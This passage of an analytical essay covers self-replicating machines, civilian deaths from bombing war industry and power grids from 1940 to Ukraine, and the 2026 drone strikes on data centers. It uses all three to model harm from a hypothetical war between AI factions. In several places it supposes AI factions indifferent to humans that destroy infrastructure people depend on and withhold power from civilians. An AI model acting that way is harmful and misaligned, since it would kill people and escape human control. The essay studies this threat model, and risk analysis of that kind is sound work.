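| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Yes, including computer worms | Computers that somebody has already built |
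| An industry of robots that build robots | Only in part, since people and outside suppliers still do essential work | Metal, power, chips and factories |
| Molecular replicators, microscopic machines that build copies from material around them | No | The right chemical elements and a source of energy |

Software spreads fastest, though only to machines that already exist. A robot industry would spread far more slowly, but it could also build chips and power stations. Molecular replicators, if anyone could make them, might spread as fast as microbes and be as tough as machines.

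All three can grow exponentially, which means that the number of copies doubles again and again. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a design that starts with a single tiny robotic arm. The arm makes a second one, the two make two more, and so on. If the number of arms doubled every day, there would be about a thousand after ten days, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty.

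No real process keeps growing this way for long. The arms in the example depend on ready-made parts, outside power and outside instructions, so cutting off any of these would stop them, and they would eventually run out of room anyway. Freitas and Merkle (2004) add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that growth can also stop because machines wear out or get damaged, or because the owner has enough of them and wants them to do something more useful than make copies.

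### Replicators that eat living things

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust in a matter of days. This became known as the gray goo problem. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to work out how fast it could happen. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.)

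Freitas assumed that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. He estimated that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and that 23 percent of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. Getting from one replicator to that mass takes 109 doublings, or about three hours. Freitas's own formula gives just over two hours because he assumed that each part of a new machine could start work before the rest was finished.

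Such a rate is physically impossible over the whole planet because of the heat. Building things atom by atom releases energy, which Freitas put at about 100 million joules per kilogram. A rough version of his calculation goes like this:

1. Processing 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms at that rate releases 5 × 10²³ joules.
2. If the Earth's surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now, so the replicators could give off that much without heating it further.
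3. Dividing the energy by the power gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

Freitas rounds this to 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter. If the last doubling took only 12 days, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water, boiling the living matter that the replicators still needed.

The heat limit would take effect early. If the replicators let the average temperature rise to 27°C, they would reach that limit after converting only 0.001 percent of all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

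Heat slows the replicators down, but it wouldn't protect people by itself. Freitas argued that the warming would give people time to notice and respond. He recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites, research on defenses, and an international moratorium on experiments with self-replicating machines that forage for themselves. He also thought defenders would have some advantages. They could prepare in advance and wouldn't have to multiply while fighting, and it is easier to break a complicated machine than to build one.

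The 20-month figure is one of the weaker parts of this case because it assumes that the replicators use energy inefficiently. If they needed only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, a figure Drexler considered theoretically possible, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency, and estimated that living things use about 38 million joules to fix each kilogram of carbon.

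Early warning is least convincing in Freitas's scenario of airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and multiply until they block the sun. Complete darkness would come only about three and a half hours after the first 1 percent of dimming, which instruments could detect. Freitas answers that sensitive dust monitors might find the replicators much earlier, but somebody would have to build and run the monitors.

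In a war between AI factions, defenders might also fail to protect living things. Each faction would have good reason to protect its own machines, but one that was indifferent to humans would have no reason to protect a forest or a wheat field unless it expected the replicators to reach its equipment next.

### Why carbon makes people the easier prey

The replicators that researchers have discussed most would be built largely from carbon, in forms similar to diamond. That makes them a strange choice of weapon against computers, as Freitas's figures for chemical composition show:

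| Element | Share of the human body by weight | Share of the Earth's crust by weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon | 22.9% | 0.032% |
| Silicon | 0.026% | 27.7% |

A human body contains about 700 times as much carbon per kilogram as rock does, and a carbon-eating replicator could also get energy by burning the body's fats and proteins. A server is mostly metal, with silicon chips and some plastic. The plastic contains carbon, but nearby trees contain far more. A faction that released such a replicator to destroy its rival's chips might kill humans and all other life while leaving many of the chips working. In practice, the weapon would be closer to human-selective than machine-selective.

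Replicators could in theory use silicon, aluminum and iron instead. Freitas found that these would grow more slowly, because rock supplies so little energy that they would have to rely on sunlight. Even with ideal conditions across all the world's land, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things. By then they would have converted roughly the top centimeter of the ground, which would also harm people because crops grow in that layer.

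The most plausible self-replicating weapon that mainly harms machines would be one that consumed a single uniform material. Freitas thought simple replicators of this kind might be the greatest near-term risk. His main example was road asphalt and tire rubber, and he also mentioned electrical wiring insulation. Such a replicator could stop the trucks that deliver people's food without directly harming anyone.

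### Fast manufacturing without gray goo

By 2004 Drexler was trying to calm the fears he had helped to start. He and Chris Phoenix published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Institute of Physics announced with the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that don't replicate themselves can manufacture things with molecular precision more simply and efficiently.

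The argument is that a useful molecular factory would work more like an ordinary factory than a bacterium. It could stay in one place and use prepared ingredients and outside power. A machine that had to survive in the wild, find its own food and digest whatever it found would need many extra abilities that wouldn't help it make products. Engineers would therefore have little reason to build one and would be very unlikely to do so by accident.

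This seems a good answer to the fear of an accident, but it is less reassuring about deliberate use, since an attacker might want exactly the abilities that a manufacturer would leave out. Phoenix and Drexler argued that other weapons made with the same technology would be easier to build and more attractive to fund. That is probably right for any faction fighting to gain something, because a replicator would be hard to confine within a border and would threaten the attacker's own territory as soon as it spread.

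Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, is less willing to dismiss gray goo. He writes that something like it has happened at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These cases show that microscopic replicators can transform a planet, but they are poor evidence that they can do so quickly, because the oxygen took many millions of years to build up.

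Nobody has built a molecular replicator, so these numbers are all calculations about hypothetical machines. Martin places nanoweapons among the long-term risks, along with advanced nuclear arms and weapons in orbit. He bases this ranking on judgment rather than measurement. He also lists faster weapons research as an effect AI could have sooner, and that research could bring the long-term risks closer.

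### Robot industry as a weapon

If Phoenix and Drexler are right that military competition matters more than gray goo, the most worrying self-replicating machines are factories that look ordinary. An industry in which robots built more robots, and the mines and power stations to supply them, could produce more drones and missiles than any fixed set of factories.

Exponential growth would make such an industry look harmless for years. The table compares two invented factions, one that starts with 1,000 robots and doubles that number every year, and one whose conventional factories add 50,000 robots a year.

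| End of year | Self-expanding industry | Conventional factories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 400,000 |
| 9 | 512,000 | 450,000 |
| 12 | 4,096,000 | 600,000 |

The self-expanding faction is behind for eight years but is nearly seven times as large as its rival by the end of year 12. Its rival would have a strong reason to attack early. Destroying half the robots always sets the industry back by one doubling, which here is a year. That means destroying 8,000 robots at the end of year 4, but more than two million at the end of year 12.

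Fighting would also slow the industry's growth, because robots making missiles would not be making more robots. If the faction put half of each year's output into weapons, its workforce would grow by 50 percent a year instead of doubling. After ten years it would have about 58 times as many robots as it started with, instead of 1,024 times. A self-expanding faction might therefore prefer a long peace followed by a short war, which gives its rival another reason to attack early.

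Shortages would slow the growth further. Freitas found that a lack of sulfur alone could make his molecular replicators up to 41 times slower. For a robot industry, the scarce input would probably be advanced chips. A faction that could make 99 percent of a robot's parts but had to buy the chips could grow only as fast as the chip factories could supply it, and those factories would be an obvious target for its rival.

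How much all this would hurt people depends first on the weapons the robots made, though a robot industry could also crowd people out in peacetime by taking land and heating the planet. Attacking the industry early would also endanger people. It is easiest to stop while it is small, but at that stage it still depends on human power stations, suppliers and workers, so an attack meant to prevent a war between machines would largely hit things that people run and need.

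## Civilian deaths from bombing war industry, 1940 to today

Attacking a rival's robot industry would extend to robots a strategy that air forces have used since 1940. They have tried to win wars by destroying the factories, fuel and electricity that armies depend on, killing hundreds of thousands of civilians. People chose the targets in all these wars, so the record can't show what an AI faction would attack, but it is much better evidence of how attacks on production affect people.

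### How far the bombs fell from their targets

In 1940, Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) tried bombing German industry by day, but it lost so many aircraft that it switched to night attacks, when crews mostly couldn't find the blacked-out factories. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, compared the crews' claims with more than 600 photographs taken during raids. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target got within five miles of it. Over Germany's industrial heartland the figure was one in ten. A circle with a five-mile radius covers 79 square miles, more than all of Washington, D.C.

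New navigation equipment helped less than the RAF had hoped. A radio system called Gee could locate an aircraft only to within a diamond three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide, according to an official history published by the Government of Canada. When 69 aircraft bombed Cologne using Gee alone in April 1942, some bombs fell ten miles away.

The US Army Air Forces flew by day and aimed at particular plants. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of their 1942 plan for the air war, assumed that bombs dropped from 20,000 feet over Europe would miss by 1,000 feet on average, so about half should have landed within that distance. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official study of the results, found that only about 20 percent did, although the share reached 70 percent in February 1945. Cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire spoiled the crews' aim, and bombers that flew in formation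 for protection dropped their bombs in a wide pattern. Bombs that missed fell on neighboring plants, built-up areas or open fields.

### From factories to whole cities

Britain bombed German cities partly because a city was the smallest target that most of its night bombers could find, and partly as deliberate policy. In February 1942 the British government told its bombers to concentrate on damaging the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. According to War on the Rocks, supporters of attacking morale had overlooked the fact that nobody quite knew what damaging morale meant or how it would help win the war.

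The RAF kept its policy of bombing cities even after its aim improved. By late 1944 better navigation had allowed it to send part of its force back to industrial targets, with notable success.

Even a very inaccurate raid could destroy a great deal. In one attack on Berlin, only five of 468 bombing photographs showed places within three miles of the aiming point, according to the Government of Canada history. The bombers still destroyed 13 industrial works and more than 2,000 houses, or about 160 houses for every industrial works.

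The attacks on Hamburg and Tokyo were among the deadliest of the war:

| | Hamburg, July–August 1943 | Tokyo, March 9–10, 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 60,000 to 100,000 in wartime German estimates, about 34,000 to 43,000 in later ones | About 80,000 to more than 100,000 |
| Damage to the city | About a third of the houses destroyed | About 16 square miles burned |
| Effect on industry | Output reportedly back to about 80 percent within five months | About 18 percent of the industrial area destroyed |

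American bombers had tried precise attacks on Japanese aircraft factories, with poor results. They then turned to firebombs, partly on the argument that small workshops scattered among Tokyo's houses supplied the big plants. The Tokyo raid used about 1,700 tons of bombs and killed roughly 50 people per ton. The Allies dropped 1.36 million tons on Germany, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). If those bombs killed 300,000 civilians, the official estimate in 1945, that is one death for every four and a half tons. (Later estimates for Germany run as high as 600,000.) The difference came mainly from fire in a crowded wooden city, and aiming more accurately at the same neighborhoods would not have reduced the deaths.

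Before the autumn of 1944, the RAF's raids on German cities killed many civilians but had no substantial effect on war production, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, where the bombs did less damage, and output usually recovered within weeks. Even direct hits on a plant often wrecked the building but left the machine tools usable. Morale fell, but people lived in a police state and most kept going to work.

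The campaign against synthetic oil plants worked much better because the plants were too large and complex to scatter, and because the Allies bombed them again whenever they restarted. Germans who repaired the plants reportedly said that the bombers would return the day after they finished. The Allies attacked Leuna, the biggest plant, 22 times and held its output to an average of 9 percent of capacity.

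The Allies bombed Germany's oil plants to cut its fuel supply, but the plants also made much of the country's nitrogen, which goes into both explosives and fertilizer. When the nitrogen supply collapsed, the government protected ammunition production by cutting agriculture's share, which passed part of the damage on to the food supply. Agriculture had received 54 percent of the nitrogen in the 1943–44 crop year. The plan for the following year was 25 percent, later reduced to zero.

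### What a smaller miss changes

The number of bombs an attacker needs depends strongly on how far the bombs usually miss. Suppose a bomb must land within 50 feet of a generator to wreck it, and half the bombs land within C feet of the aiming point. If they scatter in the usual bell-curve pattern, each bomb's chance of wrecking the generator is 1 − 0.5^((50/C)²). The table shows how many bombs would give a 90 percent chance of at least one hit.

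| Typical miss | Bombs needed | Bombs expected to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 feet | 1,329 | 1,327 |
| 500 feet | 333 | 331 |
| 100 feet | 14 | 12 |
| 50 feet | 4 | 2 |
| 10 feet | 1 | 0 |

Halving a large miss distance cuts the number of bombs needed to about a quarter, because the area over which they scatter shrinks with the square of the distance. Almost all of the 1,329 bombs in the top row would miss the generator, and they could kill many people if there were homes nearby.

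The history site Weapons and Warfare estimates that by 1991 one plane with two guided bombs could do the work of 108 B-17 bombers from the Second World War, which carried 648 bombs and 1,080 airmen. Needing 324 times fewer bombs implies that the typical miss was at least 18 times smaller.

### Iraq's power stations in 1991

The war over Kuwait in January and February 1991 was the first large test of guided bombs against a national power system. Iraq had 19 main generating stations with a capacity of 9,500 megawatts, about twice what it used. US aircraft flew 215 sorties against electrical targets, about 1 percent of their total. By the end of the war Iraq could generate less than 300 megawatts.

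Some of the cruise missiles that opened the attack carried fine conductive filaments instead of explosives. Filaments like these short-circuit the power lines they fall across, and protective switches then shut the system down. Hardly anyone dies directly, and if the equipment survives, crews can restore power once they clear the filaments.

Most of the lasting damage came from ordinary explosives. American planners wanted to disable Iraq only temporarily, so they had hoped to spare the components that would take years to rebuild, but the attacks sometimes hit them anyway. After the war, CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* reported that the country desperately needed spare parts for its power, water and sewage systems.

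Estimates of civilians killed directly by the bombing are low for such a large air campaign. Daponte (1993), in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, compared a list of 2,665 deaths, drawn mostly from eyewitness reports, with an Iraqi government tally of 2,278. Neither was complete, so she took the higher figure for each province. This gave 3,664, which she rounded down to 3,500 to allow for overreporting. The US Census Bureau estimated 5,000. MERIP's *The Other Face of War* (1991) cites an Iraqi government figure of 7,000 and describes it as about right, although it is about three times the government tally that Daponte used.

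Between 200 and 400 of these people died on February 13, when guided bombs hit a bunker in Baghdad where families were sheltering. Planners had listed the bunker as a communications post. The bombs landed where the crews aimed them, but accurate bombing does not protect civilians when the attacker is wrong about who is in the building.

The blackout harmed Iraq's leaders less than everyone else. An American airman held prisoner in Baghdad found that most places his captors took him had no electricity, but two intelligence buildings had power, and one had a working elevator. Hospitals lost power, water treatment broke down, and sewage got into the water supply.

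Global Policy Forum quotes an officer central to the air campaign, who described strategic bombing as an attack on "all those things that allow a nation to sustain itself." Critics replied that attackers should plan the indirect effects as carefully as the direct ones.

### Why estimates of the later deaths disagree

Daponte also made the best-known estimate of indirect deaths. Her calculation has four steps:

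1. She projected Iraq's 1987 census forward to 18.4 million people in 1991, of whom about 110,000 would have died in a normal year.
2. A survey in August 1991 found that 93 of every 1,000 babies were dying before their first birthday. Without the war, she expected 37.
3. She used standard tables, which link infant deaths to death rates at other ages, to estimate how many older children and adults were dying.
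4. Subtracting the normal deaths left about 111,000 extra ones from ill health in 1991, including 70,000 children under 15.

By these figures, indirect deaths outnumbered direct civilian deaths 32 to 1. Other researchers' estimates were very different. In *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990*, Dyson (2006) reviewed several of these estimates and argued that the toll among young children was very high.

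| Estimate | Who and when | Extra deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daponte | All ages, 1991 | 111,000 |
| US Census Bureau | All ages, 1991 | 70,000 |
| Team behind the August 1991 survey | Children under 5, January to August 1991 | 46,900 |
| Working group of a UN inquiry | Children under 5, 1991 to 1996 | 45,000 to 68,000 |
| Dyson | Children under 5, 1991 to 2003 | 670,000 to 880,000 |

The rows differ partly because they cover different people and years, and partly because the researchers started from different death rates. The Census Bureau estimated that infant deaths had risen from 67 to 81 per 1,000 births, a far smaller rise than Daponte's.

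The August 1991 survey is doubtful. It took two weeks, in a country that had just been through a war and two uprisings, and many of the mothers' reports lacked the date of a child's death. Three much larger surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, found only a slight rise in child deaths between 1990 and 1991. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) conclude that the 1991 survey probably underestimated the earlier death rate and overestimated the 1991 rate. If so, Daponte's total is too high, because she estimated deaths at every age from that survey's results for children.

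The highest estimates relied heavily on a 1999 survey that Saddam Hussein's government helped carry out. It seemed to show child deaths doubling and staying high, which strengthened Iraq's case for ending the economic sanctions the United Nations had imposed in 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli think the government rigged the data. Dyson had defended the survey in 2006, but he began to reverse his view in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson 2009), after two newer surveys showed no sharp increase.

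Adult deaths are no easier to count. In *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* (2016), Li, Flaxman and colleagues asked Iraqis in 2011 what had happened to their brothers and sisters, and estimated that the war had killed about 40,000 adults. But these were mainly deaths from war injuries, so the estimate gives little information about deaths from disease.

Even a perfect count of deaths would not show how many resulted from the bombing of power stations, because sanctions had been cutting imports of food and medicine since August 1990 and the uprisings after the war drove huge numbers of people from their homes. The 1991 survey recorded the sharpest rise in child deaths in the Kurdish north, where one of the uprisings took place. Daponte (2007) accepts in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties* that it can be impossible to separate the effects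 of war from those of sanctions.

A ratio of 32 indirect deaths to each direct one now looks much too high, but it still seems likely that more civilians died indirectly than directly. The UN working group's cautious figures average 7,500 to 11,000 child deaths a year, two or three times Daponte's direct toll, although sanctions probably caused many of these deaths.

Iraq is also a useful check on predictions about long blackouts. Daponte's estimate of 111,000 deaths is 0.6 percent of the population, a fifth of the toll in the invented blackout example and far below the 90 percent claimed for an EMP attack. Iraq was a milder case in some ways, because repairs began within weeks, the government already had a food-rationing system, and Iraqis depended on electricity less than Americans do. But it was also under sanctions and lost almost all its generating capacity.

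### Serbia and Ukraine

NATO used filaments again in its 1999 air war against Serbia. On the night of May 2, the filaments cut off electricity to about 70 percent of the country, and crews restored most of it within about a day. NATO repeated the attack a few days later, and in late May it bombed the power system with explosives, which also cut off water in parts of Belgrade. The whole 78-day campaign killed about 500 civilians directly.

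The filaments show that an attacker can cut off a country's electricity without killing many people. But the power came back, so an attacker might want to do more lasting damage. Serbia's longer blackouts had little time to cause indirect deaths, because the war ended in June, less than three weeks after the heaviest attacks on the grid.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy system have lasted far longer. Large-scale attacks began on October 10, 2022. In the spring of 2024 alone, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what it had needed at the peak of the previous winter. As at Leuna, the attackers kept striking plants that crews had repaired.

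Ukrainian cities are especially vulnerable in winter because many apartment buildings get heat piped from central plants. After an attack on January 9, 2026, about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, roughly half the city's total, had no heating in freezing weather. The mayor urged residents to leave temporarily if they could.

By the end of 2025 the United Nations had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths from attacks of all kinds in Ukraine, most of them unrelated to the power system. Deaths from cold or failed medical equipment are harder to count, for much the same reasons as in Iraq. There have probably been far fewer of these deaths than one might expect from the damage, because Ukraine could import electricity, generators and spare transformers from friendly neighbors. Iraq could not do so under sanctions, and a region caught between two AI factions might have no friendly neighbors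 to import from.

### Precision and shared systems

Better aim has clearly reduced direct deaths. Attackers in 1991 and 1999 could wreck a power station without leveling the district around it, so their campaigns killed thousands and hundreds of civilians respectively, rather than hundreds of thousands. Part of the reduction came from policy, since these attackers were also trying not to kill civilians.

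Precision does much less to prevent indirect deaths when civilians and war industry depend on the same target. A hospital loses the same electricity whether one bomb destroys the power station or a thousand do. Precision can even increase these deaths, because an attacker that needs only a few bombs for each power station can hit all of them in a week. In the Second World War, American planners repeatedly chose not to target the German and Japanese power systems, partly because they thought the plants were too numerous and scattered.

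As in an EMP blackout, the number of indirect deaths depends mostly on how soon the power comes back. That in turn depends on which parts the attacker breaks, whether it attacks again, and whether anyone outside sends help.

### How far the comparison holds for AI factions

The attackers in these wars had reasons for restraint that an AI faction might lack. International law now requires commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. Public opinion also matters. American commanders sharply cut back their attacks on Baghdad after the deaths in the bunker there. A government also fears retaliation against its own cities. An AI faction might have no voters or cities of its own, and no court could easily punish it.

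These restraints have sometimes had little effect, however. Germany had killed more than 40,000 people by bombing British cities, and those attacks did more to build support for bombing Hamburg than to prevent it. An AI faction with no restraints might therefore be much more dangerous than the governments of 1991 or 1999, but not clearly more dangerous than those of 1943.

An AI faction bombing a rival's war industry might kill fewer people directly than the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo did, partly because it would probably aim better. Much of the killing in those cities was also meant to make people give up or stop working, and an AI faction would have little reason to try that unless its rival still depended on people.

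The indirect deaths are more worrying. American planners tried to spare the Iraqi equipment that would take longest to replace, because they wanted only a short disruption. An AI faction trying to shut down its rival's compute for good would want to destroy that kind of equipment, since a data center can run on generators during a short blackout. Filaments would be little use to the faction, except perhaps to cause confusion during another attack.

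Civilian deaths also depend on how the defender uses the supplies it has left. Iraq's intelligence service had electricity while hospitals did not, and Germany made shells with nitrogen that its farmers needed for fertilizer. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, returned some nitrogen to agriculture a few weeks before the war ended. By his own account, he had decided that the war was lost and that the next harvest should be protected. An AI faction indifferent to people would have no such reason to give up its last working power station to civilians.

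## The strikes on data centers in 2026

States began bombing large data centers in 2026. Iran struck Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, Russia struck sites in Ukraine from September, and Ukraine struck Russian sites in October. These strikes are the first direct evidence of what happens to machines and people when the target is compute rather than the factories and power stations of earlier wars. People chose the targets in all three campaigns, so none was a war between AI systems.

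### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

On March 1, Iranian drones hit three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and storage to other organizations. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centers. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Its state television said the strikes were meant to highlight the sites' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to The Intercept.

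AWS told customers that, besides the damage from the explosions, the strikes had disrupted the power supply and water from fire suppression had done further harm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Drones hit the AWS sites in Bahrain again in April, according to Tangermann (2026), *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*. An attack that spring also damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

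No single figure describes how long the outage lasted, because it varied so much between customers. Those with copies of their data elsewhere could restart in another region. Others never got their data back. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* gives the position on September 15, six months after the first strikes. AWS had permanently lost the customer data in one of three "availability zones" in the Emirates and in every zone in Bahrain, and it was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirati zones. (A zone is a cluster of one or more data centers within a region.)

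### Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers

Russian forces began hitting data centers and telecommunications sites in Kyiv on September 23. These strikes were a small part of a bombardment in which Russia launched more than 2,200 attack drones at Ukraine in one week. It isn't clear which weapon hit each data center that month.

Several of the centers occupied parts of ordinary office buildings. A strike on September 25 damaged one owned by the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The next day a strike shut down a center run by another company, Cosmonova, and interrupted several television channels. Some people in Kyiv lost internet access, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By October 1, Russia had destroyed a third company's center, as The New Voice of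 Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* reports.

On October 19, a ballistic missile hit a Datagroup center and damaged it beyond repair. Datagroup again switched to backup sites. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* lists about ten other digital sites that Russia had damaged in Kyiv. One was a hub where networks exchange traffic, and its loss cut off subscribers as far away as Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi. Most of the reported disruptions were temporary, but the companies have not said how long each one lasted.

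### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in four days. Ukraine said it was retaliating. The first strike, on October 8, started a fire at Sasovo and shut the site down. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connections to Yandex's network then fell to about 70 percent of normal. The second strike disabled several modules of a much larger site at Kaluga, and the third, on October 11, took a site near Vladimir offline.

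Yandex had prepared for the loss of one of its six data centers by regularly running drills in which it switched one off and moved the work to the others. As a simplification, suppose the six were equally large and Yandex needed five of them to run everything. It could then lose one without a shortage, but losing two would leave it with 80 percent of the capacity it needed, and the damage at Kaluga would have reduced that further. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud storage service went into emergency mode, and an analyst quoted by Meduza concluded that the company had run out of spare capacity.

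Yandex restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that experts estimated replacing the equipment would take about six months.

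All three of Yandex's supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models, were at the sites Ukraine hit. They run on Nvidia chips that sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. Yandex moved all three to a new location that month, which suggests at least some of the hardware was worth saving.

On October 14, drones hit a data center at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank said all its services were running normally. According to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, some commentators took this as evidence that Sberbank protected its sites better than Yandex did. The evidence is weak because the site was still under construction and its supercomputer was not due to start work until 2027, so there may have been little to disrupt. Attacks on Russian data centers continued into November, according to Ветохин (2026), *Восстановление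 после атак*, on the Russian news site FederalPress.

### Why data centers are easy to hit

Data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet. The Kaluga site covers 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. If it were a single square building, each side would be nearly 1,200 feet long. Modern drones can be much more accurate than Second World War bombers, but even a bomber that typically missed by 1,000 feet would have hit a building that size with about one bomb in four, compared with roughly one in 600 for the generator in the earlier example.

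A data center also can't move. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts data centers with the B-1 bombers that the United States flew out of Britain in October to protect them. Most data centers stand above ground, where they are hard to hide, and their owners planned for burglars, hackers and natural disasters. Yandex seems to have given little thought to air attack. On the day of the third strike, it changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for damage from drones and missiles.

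An attacker can stop the chips without hitting them by cutting off their power or cooling. In the Gulf, the water used to put out the fires also caused damage.

The low price of drones makes data centers harder to defend. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, the head of the energy company Constellation asks who would insure a $20 billion site that a $5,000 drone can take out. One small drone would be unlikely to destroy a whole campus, and at Kaluga the drones disabled only some of the modules. But even if it took a thousand drones, they would cost $5 million, or one four-thousandth of the price of the site. The Emirates have since begun revising their plans for a giant AI campus.

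### What copying data saved

Cloud companies protect data by storing copies in more than one place. A copy in another zone of the same region is enough if a fire or power failure stops one data center. AWS admitted that the Iranian strikes damaged several zones at once, which was more than it had designed its regional services to withstand. Copies in other regions survived, and AWS said most customers had restarted from those copies or from data they could still reach.

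Backups made a similar difference in Russia. Yandex permanently lost 2.84 percent of the customer data in its cloud, which Meduza estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes. All of it belonged to customers who had no backups on the platform, while those who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex Disk, the company's file storage service for the public, also lost no data. Чикало reports in *Яндекс Диск сохранил все данные в результате сбоя* that 99.9 percent of its users' files were available again on December 2, nearly two months after the strikes.

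These figures come from the companies, which have an interest in understating their losses and in blaming customers for the losses they do report. The pattern is still plausible, because a drone that hits one building doesn't destroy a copy stored in another.

An AI faction could save its models in the same way. Losing its equipment would be more serious. Experts expected Yandex to need about six months to replace its equipment.

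### People hurt at the sites

The strikes injured very few people at the data centers, as far as anyone has reported.

| Place and date | People killed or hurt |
| --- | --- |
| Emirates and Bahrain, March and April | No figure found |
| Kyiv, September 27 | Three injured, including two children |
| Kyiv, October 19 | No Datagroup employees hurt; one person killed and eight injured in the whole attack on the city |
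| Sasovo, October 8 | None |
| Kaluga, October 9 | No employees hurt |
| Vladimir region, October 11 | No figure found |
| Balakovo, October 14 | No figure found |

The September figure is from Ukraine's president, reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children*. Xinhua's *1 killed in Russian strikes on Ukrainian data center, military-industrial facilities* (2026) gives the toll for October 19, when Russia fired 16 ballistic missiles at Kyiv and the surrounding region, so the death may be unrelated to the data center. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that nobody was injured at Sasovo. For Kaluga, the Russian state broadcaster's *"Яндекс" сообщил о состоянии дата‑центров* (Акинина, 2026) relays Yandex's own statement. The places with no figure may also have had casualties.

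Yandex lost two of its six data centers and part of a third, apparently with no injuries at the two sites for which casualty figures are available. A drone carrying explosives kills people at least as easily as it wrecks servers, but few people were close to these explosions, so the results resembled those of a machine-selective weapon. The Kaluga site is in an industrial park, whereas many of Kyiv's data centers were in a crowded city, where a strike on one of them injured two children. The harm to people from strikes on other data centers would therefore depend heavily on how many live nearby.

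### Harm far from the buildings

Many more people suffered from the loss of the services. In the Gulf, the strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms. In Russia, people had trouble hailing taxis, ordering food, using maps and reading email, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Government agencies and private companies that used Yandex's infrastructure had problems too.

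Some of the effects were more serious. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes complaints from people whose money was frozen in Yandex's payment service. One had kept all their money there and couldn't buy food. Users also reported problems with an airport's online services and with apps that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which were not fighting in the war, couldn't order taxis or food.

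The strikes harmed people who used the machines, even though those people's own electricity and water still worked. This differs from a blackout, which harms people because they share a power grid with the machines. An attack on compute, however precise, can therefore harm people hundreds of kilometers away.

Most of this harm was inconvenience or temporary hardship. People could pay in cash if they had some, and someone with diabetes could go back to finger-prick tests. Nobody seems to have counted indirect deaths, and those caused by a failed app would be hard to identify. The number is probably small compared with the death tolls of long blackouts, because hospitals and waterworks mostly kept running. It could be much larger in a country whose hospitals relied on AI systems in distant data centers to choose treatments or run equipment.

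In Ukraine, losing a connection could also expose people to other weapons, because a missile may kill people who would have taken shelter if an air raid alert had reached them. The foreign minister accused Russia of attacking data centers to cut off the networks that carry these alerts. Ukraine has an interest in describing the strikes this way, and a Ukrainian presidential adviser said Russia could not cut the country off from the internet completely.

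### When a data center is a lawful target

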